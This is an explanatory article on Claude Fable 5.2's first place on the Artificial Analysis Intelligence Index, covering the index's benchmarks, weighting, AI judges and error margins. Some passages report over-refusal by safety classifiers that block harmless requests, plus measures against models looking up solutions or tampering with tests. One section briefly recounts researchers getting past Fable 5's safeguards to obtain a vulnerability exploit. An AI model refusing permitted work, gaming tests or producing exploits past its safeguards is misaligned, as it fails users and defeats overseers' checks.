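# Claude Fable 5.2's first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

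## What happened in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model, a computer program that learned to read and write from large amounts of text and can also operate other software. The American company Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both as models for the most daunting technical problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes scores for their capability, price and speed, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and listed it first.

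The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that allow models to be compared. One of them, FrontierCode, consists of difficult programming tasks. According to Anthropic, which reported results on the test in June, a model passes only if its code also meets the standards of a high-quality production codebase.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks Fable 5.2 first of 74 models, 25 points above the median score of 40 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis compares a proprietary model, one whose developer does not let others download it, with all models in the same price band. Fable 5.2 is in the top band, which starts at $1 per million tokens and has no upper limit. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part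 of one, and developers bill by them. A million tokens, the most that Fable 5.2 can take in at once, is about 1,500 A4 pages. The median price in the top band is a quarter of Fable 5.2's, so the 25-point lead is over a broad field that includes much cheaper models and does not show how far Fable 5.2 is ahead of its closest rivals.

The listing doesn't give the day, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reported the score and the first place on 11 November, two days after the release. The firms named as users of the model include the trading and investment firms Jump Trading and Balyasny, and the software company Box.

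### Who Artificial Analysis is

Artificial Analysis was founded in 2023 and has 47 employees, according to Built In LA's *Artificial Analysis, Inc*. Its founders are Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive and a former McKinsey consultant, and George Cameron, the chief product officer, who also came from consulting. The head office is in San Francisco. The company measures AI models, the cloud services that run them and the chips those services use. By August 2026 it reported having tested more than 500 models, according to *AI benchmarking and evaluation*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer.

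Artificial Analysis lists eight backers on its website, all individuals, including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Ng. Friedman and Gross had provided seed funding by early 2026, according to AI Engineer. The public website is free. Revenue comes from enterprises that want data to help them choose which AI to adopt, and from AI companies that want private benchmarking. The source for this account of revenue is a machine-written interview summary published by Summify, but it fits the services listed in Artificial Analysis' *FAQ*, which include data access, custom benchmarking and advisory work.

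With the second group of customers, Artificial Analysis is selling services to companies of the kind it ranks. It has also worked directly with Anthropic. When Anthropic released the previous Fable model on 1 September, Artificial Analysis announced that it had "supported" the company with an evaluation before release, in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Testing before release is common, and it lets an outside evaluator publish a score on the first day. Nothing in these arrangements shows that a business relationship has ever changed a score. Artificial Analysis calls itself independent, and no AI developer appears among its listed backers, but it has dealings with the developers whose products it measures.

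The index has a wide audience. Artificial Analysis states that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic refer to its work publicly, as do Bloomberg, *The Economist*, J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve, but it does not specify how each of them uses the data. In August 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison used the index in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”* to show how far small models had come. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), scored 52, one point below a model with 753 billion. Anthropic includes AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work that counts towards the index, in the results table on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

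### One model under two names

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all of Anthropic's users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic says it set these limits because the model's abilities in these fields could help someone carry out far-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The company did not remove the abilities because they are also useful to people who defend computer networks or develop drugs.

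Fable's safeguards work mainly through classifiers, smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and check both the user's requests and the model's output. If a classifier detects a potentially harmful request, it stops Fable from responding and another Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. In most Claude applications, requests flagged by the cybersecurity classifiers go to Claude Opus 4.8, and those flagged by the biology classifiers go to Claude Opus 5. Both models are older and less capable than Fable 5.2. Developers who connect their own software to the model have to set up fallback themselves. According to an Anthropic help page, users of Fable 5 and 5.1 could turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then paused the conversation, and the user could reword the message or send it to a less capable model.

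Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". Anthropic made the margin larger for the first Fable model than for any earlier launch, but fallback still occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, by the company's early count. The newest model is 55% less likely than its predecessor to block a safe prompt, according to company figures reported on launch day in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

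Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with the default fallback switched on, so the score of 65 measures the service that an ordinary customer gets, including any answers from an Opus model, not the underlying model alone. Anthropic published results for both versions on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than one point on that test. The effect would probably be much larger on tests of hacking or protein design, for which Anthropic's table has figures for Mythos 5.2 but not Fable 5.2.

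### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2 was the third Fable model in five months. The line goes back to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave in April 2026 only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, since it judged its safeguards not yet strong enough for a general release. The main dates after that are these:

- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners.
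- **12 June:** The US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned, one day after the government lifted the controls.
- **1 September:** Fable 5.1 became generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).
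- **22 September:** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.
- **9 November:** Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

The withdrawal in June followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. It repeated the work with several less capable models, which found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. This history helps explain why Anthropic advertised the reduction in wrongly blocked prompts in November.

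Opus 5.5 belongs to a separate line of Claude models. Anthropic offers Fable for the hardest work and Opus for general use, but the two lines overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) put the new model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Fable 5.1 was then three weeks old, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) had described it and its sister model as the most advanced in the world for coding and knowledge work.

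Fable 5.2 put the Fable line ahead again on most of Anthropic's own benchmarks, but Anthropic still advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A week after the release, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly wrote in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage lies in tasks that are difficult, very complex or long. He continued to use Opus 5.5 for most things and preferred it for editing.

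### The conditions of a test run

A model's results depend partly on how the tester runs it, and two conditions matter most for the index.

The effort setting, which runs from low to max, controls how much a model reasons and works before it finishes. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports from Anthropic's tests that Fable 5.2 at high effort matches Opus 5.5's score on FrontierCode for roughly half the cost. At the next level, "xhigh", it leads by 49.1% to 45.5%. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at max for the score of 65, but many customers will use lower settings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic advises developers to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and to consider a bigger model before going to max.

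The other condition is the harness, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its steps. It matters most in agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a terminal or a set of files, instead of giving a single answer. For example, during early testing for the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 made a change throughout a program of 50 million lines in one day. Stripe estimated, according to Anthropic, that a team working by hand would have needed more than two months. For such work, the model has to open files, edit them, run the program and respond to errors, and it can do none of that without a harness.

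A good harness can make up for weaknesses in a model. Earlier Claude models struggled with the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even when their harness gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. Comparing the progress of a model that had maps and navigation aids with that of a model that didn't would measure the aids as well as the models. When Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had outperformed other leading models on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it therefore limited the claim to models that ran on the same harness.

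## How the Intelligence Index is calculated

The index divides its weight equally among four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, launched the current generation of the index on 27 October, 13 days before Fable 5.2 came out. Version 5.0.1 followed in November with more robust grading for the physics test, CritPt. The methodology that Artificial Analysis publishes for that version lists nine tests:

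| Test | Weight | Items | Attempts per item | Grader | Unpublished material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | 91 | 1 | AI judges | Tasks, files and rubrics |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Program | Tasks |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | AI judge | None |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Program and AI judge | Tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | Program | None |
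| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | 3 | Program | None |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 | Program | Choice of problems, answers |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | AI judge | Questions |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | AI judge | None |

All models get the same instructions, without worked examples. Most of the tests use pass@1, the share of first attempts that succeed. Where a model attempts each task three or five times, its score is the average over all the attempts. If a connection to a model fails, Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times and then reviews the case by hand. A model can lose points when a provider's safety filter blocks a question, but Artificial Analysis considers the effect on scores immaterial.

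### Knowledge work

AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis says in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) that it built the test with professionals from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. The four projects cover data science, product management, banking operations and strategy in heavy industry. For each task, the model receives instructions and a large collection of files, such as emails, chat logs, spreadsheets and interview transcripts, some of which contradict each other. The collections include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The model works on an isolated computer without internet access for up to 500 turns, then submits finished files.

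All 91 tasks are private, but Artificial Analysis has published a fifth project as a demonstration. It concerns due diligence, the checks a buyer or investor makes on a company before a deal. In the published example, the model delivers a market overview as a PDF, along with its source file.

AI judges grade each submission in three ways. They check it against a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria, some of which concern requirements that appear only in the source files. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. When the test came out in June, the best model met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

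Artificial Analysis combines the three results into an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses in head-to-head comparisons. The two quality comparisons already have winners, but the rubric does not, so Artificial Analysis pairs up models and gives the win to the one with the better rubric result. It then fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a statistical model that allows for judges who are not fully reliable. On the conventional Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

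AutomationBench-AA uses tasks from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. The model works for up to 50 turns in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Each task has objectives the model must achieve and guardrails it must not break. In a hypothetical customer-support task, the objectives might be to find a complaint, open a repair ticket and alert the account manager, and a guardrail might be to leave the customer's billing record unchanged. A model that completed two of the three objectives would score 67%, but a model that completed all three and changed the billing record would score zero. A program checks the final state of the applications, so this test needs no AI judge.

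GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, tests whether a model can answer professional questions about long documents. Its 100 tasks use 4,592 pages, an average of 46 per task, and the evidence may be in tables, charts or footnotes. The model gets the full text and, if it can process images, pictures of the pages. It answers once, without tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna then judges the answer on each criterion separately, without access to the document or the name of the model that wrote it.

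An attempt at a GDP.pdf task counts only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have almost 13 criteria on average. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 26% of the time. This explains why the best score at the launch of version 5 was only 33%. Surge AI runs the same tasks with a different judge and gives models the original PDF. Artificial Analysis warns that its results and Surge AI's are not comparable.

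### Coding

FrontierCode 2.0 comes from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. A model has to change a real open-source program, for example to fix a bug users have reported. The change must be good enough that a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the program, would accept it.

Hidden tests check whether the changed program works, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges the rubric criteria that need a reader. Some criteria are "blocking", which Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes as covering faults that a maintainer would treat as hard stops during a review. An attempt that fails one of these scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted score across the rubric. A scanner also checks the record of the model's work, and an attempt scores zero if the model looked up the solution. For the first version of the benchmark, released in June, more than 20 maintainers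 spent about 40 hours on each task, and Cognition's researchers reviewed every task by hand.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, by volunteers and by researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests models on tasks in a terminal, a window where users control a computer by typing commands. The tasks range from system administration to security and training other models. The 2025 edition included modernising a program in the old language COBOL, configuring a web server and recovering a password. Each task is graded by its own set of tests instead of a rubric, and the model must pass all of them to get any credit. To prevent tampering, the tests run in a separate environment that the model cannot reach.

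The details are still changing. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now labels the index version 5.0.2 and also lists Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated grading programs.

### Science

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same method to research. Experts selected and reviewed each of its 70 tasks, which come from real scientific practice. Nineteen are in the life sciences, 17 in the physical sciences, 17 in mathematics, nine in engineering and eight in the earth sciences. Models can take up to 1,000 steps. Each command must finish within 30 seconds, so a model has to run longer calculations in the background and retrieve the results later.

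CritPt consists of unpublished, research-level physics problems. The model works in an offline environment with Python and submits its derivation and an answer in a fixed form, which may be a number, a formula or a short program. The CritPt team's server grades the answer, running test cases if it is a program.

Artificial Analysis counts only 40 of the full set's 70 problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Excluding those 30 makes the test more useful for separating strong models, but it also means the score covers only the harder problems. A model that solves the 30 easier problems and 61% of the rest would score about 78% on the full set, but the index uses 61%.

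### General knowledge

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. It is the only test that enters the index as two numbers. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, has a weight of 10%. The other 5% goes to the non-hallucination rate, which rewards a model for declining a question instead of giving a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model tried to answer, out of those it did not get right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The non-hallucination rate is 100% minus this share.

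The index penalizes guessing heavily, even though accuracy has twice the weight of non-hallucination. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and 20% wrongly, and declines the other 20%, has a hallucination rate of 50%, because it answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right. It earns 6 index points for accuracy and 2.5 for non-hallucination, for a total of 8.5. If it had guessed on the questions it declined and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise to 70%, worth 7 points. But it would no longer have declined any questions, so its non-hallucination score would fall to zero and its total to 7. From the same starting point, a single extra guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than 77% chance of being right.

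HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Half of its 1,000 questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. The model being tested has no tools and gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. GPT-5.6 Luna checks whether the answer matches the official one. At launch, the two leading models both scored 78% on the reasoning half but 58% and 50% on the knowledge half.

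### From nine tests to one number

With every result on a scale from 0 to 100, the index is:

Index = 0.15 × AA-Briefcase + 0.05 × AutomationBench-AA + 0.05 × GDP.pdf + 0.15 × FrontierCode + 0.10 × Terminal-Bench + 0.15 × Terminal-Bench-Science + 0.10 × CritPt + 0.10 × Omniscience accuracy + 0.05 × Omniscience non-hallucination + 0.10 × HLE-Diamond

Most of the results are already percentages. An Elo rating isn't, so Artificial Analysis converts it with a published formula:

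AA-Briefcase = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to test scores, counting ratings below 500 as 0 and ratings above 2500 as 100. It fixes the scale by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000, which converts to a score of 25. Between 500 and 2500, every 100 Elo points add 5 points to the test score and 0.75 to the index.

Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparisons. To keep old index scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index on the day it adds the model, while the rating on the public leaderboard can still change. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) points out that anyone who calculates the index from the current rating may therefore get a slightly different total. Raschka calculates the four category scores himself from the published results. For Mistral Large 4, he got 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding,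 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. These scores average 26.05, compared with the official total of 26.0.

Claude Opus 5.5, the leader when version 5 came out, makes a fuller example. Artificial Analysis gave its scores on four tests in the launch article:

- **FrontierCode:** 46 × 0.15 = 6.9
- **Terminal-Bench-Science:** 59 × 0.15 = 8.85
- **CritPt:** 61 × 0.10 = 6.1
- **HLE-Diamond:** 68 × 0.10 = 6.8

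These add up to 28.65 of the model's 58 points and account for half of the weight, so the other half must add about 29.35. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists Opus 5.5 with an Elo of 1796, which converts to 64.8 and adds about 9.7 points if the frozen rating is close to the current one. The remaining points, roughly 19.6, would have to come from AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, Terminal-Bench and AA-Omniscience, which requires an average score of about 56 on those tests.

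The launch article also gives Opus 5.5 a score of 48 on AA-Omniscience, but the formula does not use this figure. It is the test's own net score, which subtracts points for wrong answers.

### How precise the score is

The general testing rules in the methodology include no margin of error for the index as a whole, but readers can estimate one from the number of tasks.

The estimate treats the tasks in each test as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a test with n tasks and a score of p, written as a fraction, the standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For CritPt, with 40 tasks and a score of 0.61, this upper limit is 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

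The table below applies the formula to Opus 5.5. Scores marked with an asterisk are assumptions based on what leading models achieve. Their exact values make little difference, because the formula's result changes slowly with the score.

| Test | Score | Items | Standard error | Standard error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59 | 70 | 5.9 | 0.88 |
| CritPt, hard subset | 61 | 40 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
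| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46 | 132 | 4.3 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60* | 66 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| GDP.pdf | 30* | 100 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Omniscience accuracy | 60* | 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 75* | 657 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
| Omniscience non-hallucination | 50* | 1,200 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

The non-hallucination rate has only 1,200 items here because it leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly.

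The combined error is 1.5 index points, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the last column. It is smaller than their plain sum because errors in separate tests partly cancel out. Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0 produce about 96% of the combined variance. These four tests have half of the weight but only 308 tasks in total. AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, adds almost nothing to the error.

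This sum does not yet include AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis reports an interval of −10 to +11 points around Opus 5.5's Elo, which is less than 0.1 points on the index. That interval may reflect only the number of comparisons and not the choice of tasks. A more cautious calculation treats the 91 tasks as the sample. A model that wins about half of its comparisons then has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points in its win rate, or about 36 Elo points. This is 0.27 points on the index and raises the combined standard error only from 1.50 to 1.53.

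A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a score of 58 would have an interval of roughly 55 to 61. This width is close to an upper limit, because the formula assumes that a model either always solves a given task or never does, in which case repeated attempts add no information. If all the tasks in a test were equally hard, repeated attempts would be as informative as extra tasks, and the standard error would fall to about 0.9. Real tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so the true standard error is probably closer to 1.5. Partial credit in FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA also reduces it a little.

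#### Comparing two models

The margin is smaller for the difference between two models because both take the same tests. If a test happens to contain unusually hard tasks, both scores fall, so the difference changes less.

If model A solves 24 of the 40 CritPt problems and model B solves 28, with one attempt per problem, their scores differ by 10 percentage points. Had they worked on separate sets of 40 problems, the standard error of the difference would be 10.6 points, and the result would mean little. Since they worked on the same problems, the standard error would be only 4.7 points if B solved everything A solved plus four more.

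For the whole index, the gain depends on the correlation, r, between the two models' results, which measures how consistently they succeed and fail on the same tasks. With a standard error of 1.53 points for each model, the standard error of the difference is 1.53 × √(2(1 − r)), which is 2.2 points if r is zero, 1.5 if it is 0.5 and 1.0 if it is 0.8.

At the launch of version 5, Opus 5.5 had 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol had 55. A one-point lead is within the margin of error in all of these cases. A three-point lead is about two standard errors at a correlation of 0.5 and about three at 0.8, so it would be fairly good evidence that the leading model is better at tasks of this kind.

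These figures do not cover errors that would remain even with more tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs benchmarks, once averaged 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs of a test, and its result still differed from published ones. It attributed the gap to differences in test settings, and noted that testers often do not report the prompt and temperature they used. Artificial Analysis reports its settings and applies them to every model. This makes its rankings fairer, but its choice of harness could still favour some models.

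### Training on the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without improving the model in general by training it on the test's questions or close copies of them. This problem, usually called contamination, can also happen by accident, because training data includes large parts of the internet.

Artificial Analysis has responded by moving weight to unpublished material. In September, it doubled the share of private, held-out tests to 40% to prevent gaming, according to *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 raised the share to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* marks four of the nine tests as private: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience. These four make up 50% of the index. The other 10% comes from CritPt, which has a private list of problems and held-out answers.

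The remaining 40% of the index comes from four tests that anyone can download. If training on them raised a model's score by 10 points on each, the index would rise by 4 points, more than twice the standard error calculated above. The published scores contain no evidence that this has happened to any particular model, but a narrow lead that came entirely from these tests would be more suspect than one from the private tests.

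To test a commercial model, Artificial Analysis must send even unpublished tasks to the developer's servers, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, where they could be exposed. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required user data to be retained, which would have exposed the private test set. Holding back the answers, as CritPt does, gives better protection, since a developer who stored the questions would still have to solve them.

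FrontierCode's tasks come from real public programs, so a model with internet access might find a published solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the previous version already distinguished legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution, which scored zero. The scanner can catch a model that looks up an answer during the test, but it cannot detect whether the model saw the answer in training.

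Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because researchers can't inspect the private tests for faulty questions as they can the public ones, and have to trust Artificial Analysis and its partners. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of the index, are private tests that Artificial Analysis designs, runs and grades itself. It publishes sample material for both. For AA-Omniscience, it adjusted the public sample so that models get similar results on the public and private questions, which gives outsiders an indirect check.

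### AI models as judges

AI judges help grade five tests that make up 60% of the index's weight: AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. A judge may be biased toward work by its own developer's models, or toward work that resembles its own. OpenAI models are the only AI judges on four of these tests, which together make up 45% of the weight, and OpenAI's models compete for first place.

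A judge model may favour models from its own developer, but it has little room to do so on AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where it compares a short answer with an official one. Artificial Analysis chose the judge for HLE-Diamond after checking candidates against human judgement. In August, it also switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge on three tests, two of them earlier versions of AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. The previous judges were models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and that the overall rankings stayed largely the same, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still in first place. If judges strongly favoured their own developer's models on such questions, the change should have moved OpenAI's models up.

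That evidence does not extend to tests in which the judge assesses quality. On AA-Briefcase, where the scope for preference is greatest, Artificial Analysis uses three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One judge decides each comparison, and the comparisons are spread evenly among the three, so a judge that favoured its own developer's models could affect only about a third of them. The same judge always handles a given rubric criterion, so every model faces the same strictness on that criterion. But using several judges would not correct a preference that all three might share, such as one for long or polished documents.

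FrontierCode limits the problem in another way, since it uses hidden tests to check whether the code works. The judge's opinion still matters, because an attempt that fails even one blocking criterion scores zero.

### The choice of weights

Artificial Analysis chose the weights in the index by judgement, including the quarter given to science. Other reasonable weights would sometimes change the order of the models.

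The launch scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show how easily this can happen. Opus 5.5 averaged 59.8 in science and Astra 66.6, but Opus 5.5 was ahead by about 3.6 points over the other three categories together. Raising the weight of science from 25% to roughly 35%, and reducing the others in proportion, would have tied the two models. (The 35% figure is approximate because Astra's CritPt score came from a run at high effort and its total from runs at max.) A laboratory choosing a model for research might well prefer those weights.

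The official weights also do not fully describe how much each test affects the ranking, because a test on which models get similar scores has little influence even if its weight is large. AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench-Science each have a weight of 15%. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5.5 is 124 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is worth 0.9 index points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Opus 5.5 leads by 59% to 34%, which is worth 3.75 points. The difference is partly due to the Elo scale, which is spread over 2,000 points. With a range of 1,000, the AA-Briefcase lead would have counted twice as much. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to change these settings as models improve so that the index continues to separate them.

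Replacing tests can matter even more than how they are weighted. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 3 points under version 4.3 and 12 under version 5. Artificial Analysis presents this as open-weight models falling further behind, but the comparison depends on the new selection of tests.

The chosen weights are at least simple and public. A reader who disagrees with them can calculate a different average from the individual test results. Raschka does something similar when he shows the four categories separately.

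The index consists mainly of English text, so a customer who works in Hindi or Swahili learns little from it directly. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limit and publishes a separate multilingual index covering 16 languages. Images play a small part in two of the tests. HLE-Diamond includes a picture in 272 of its 1,000 questions. A model that cannot process images gets only the text of these questions but is still graded on them. If it answered none of them correctly, it would lose up to 2.7 index points.

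### Whether the average measures intelligence

Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index has limitations and may not suit every use, but calls it a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The name "Intelligence Index" implies the stronger claim that it measures intelligence.

Psychologists face a similar question when they combine several tests into an IQ score. Their main justification is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that the tests have something in common. The same is partly true of AI models. Those with high totals usually score higher than weaker ones on most of the nine tests.

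The exceptions are large, however. When version 5 came out, six models led at least one test. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 67%, but only 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra reached 63%. Both tests use the same harness and all-or-nothing grading, and both have the model work in a terminal. A single number for general ability would not have predicted that result, and someone choosing a model for system administration would have done better to ignore the total.

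The tests cover only work with clear instructions and a result that a program or a judge can grade soon afterwards. On AA-Briefcase, a model works on each task in a separate run and does not carry over its earlier submissions, so even this test of long projects does not show whether a model learns from one week to the next. The model also cannot ask a colleague or client a question. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes the wider difficulty for testers in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026): "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means making a score go up, and developers have a much clearer method for doing that than anyone has for creating meaningful tests of the most advanced models.

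The effort setting is another reason for caution about the name "Intelligence Index". With the same training, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at max effort and 35 at low effort, which was one point behind Claude Haiku 5.5, a lighter Anthropic model, at max effort. The index therefore measures how well a model performs on nine kinds of task with a given amount of computation.

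## Fable 5.2's results against its rivals and earlier leaders

Fable 5.2's closest rival is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was in second place by 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2 came out. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had 57 points, so GPT-6.2 Astra has about 62, though this could be off by a point because the published scores are rounded.

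The table below compares Fable 5.2's leads with the standard errors estimated above. The last three columns show each lead divided by the standard error of the difference, for three values of the correlation r.

| Model | Score | Fable 5.2's lead | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
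| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 8 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.3 |

Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by more than the usual threshold of two standard errors, even if r is zero. Its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra passes that threshold only if r is about 0.5 or higher. Leading models probably fail on many of the same tasks, so Fable 5.2 is likely better than GPT-6.2 Astra at this kind of work, but a different selection of tasks could have reversed their order.

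Opus 5.5 scores one point higher here than it did when version 5 of the index came out, probably because version 5.0.1 changed how CritPt is graded. A gain of a few percentage points on that test can raise the rounded total by one.

Fable 5.2 was still first at the start of December. Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, but Artificial Analysis (2026) called it a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. In its next announcements, up to 1 December, Artificial Analysis covered a small open-weight model, a robot simulation and a safety index, and reported no new leader.

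### Results on the individual tests

The next table gives results from Artificial Analysis's articles and the AA-Briefcase leaderboard. Positions are as of 17 November. Most of the figures for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra date from the launch of version 5, but three of GPT-6 Astra's are from September. The November article gives only the total for Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
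|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1781 | 1653 or less | 1796 | 1653 or less |
| AutomationBench-AA | – | – | – | 68.5% |
| GDP.pdf | – | – | – | 33.2% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | – | – | 46% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | – | – | 59.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | behind GPT-6.2 Astra | first | 59% | 63% |
| CritPt, hard subset | first | second | 61% | 72% |
| Omniscience accuracy | first | second | – | – |
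| Omniscience non-hallucination | – | 41% | – | – |
| HLE-Diamond | first | second | 68% | 64% |

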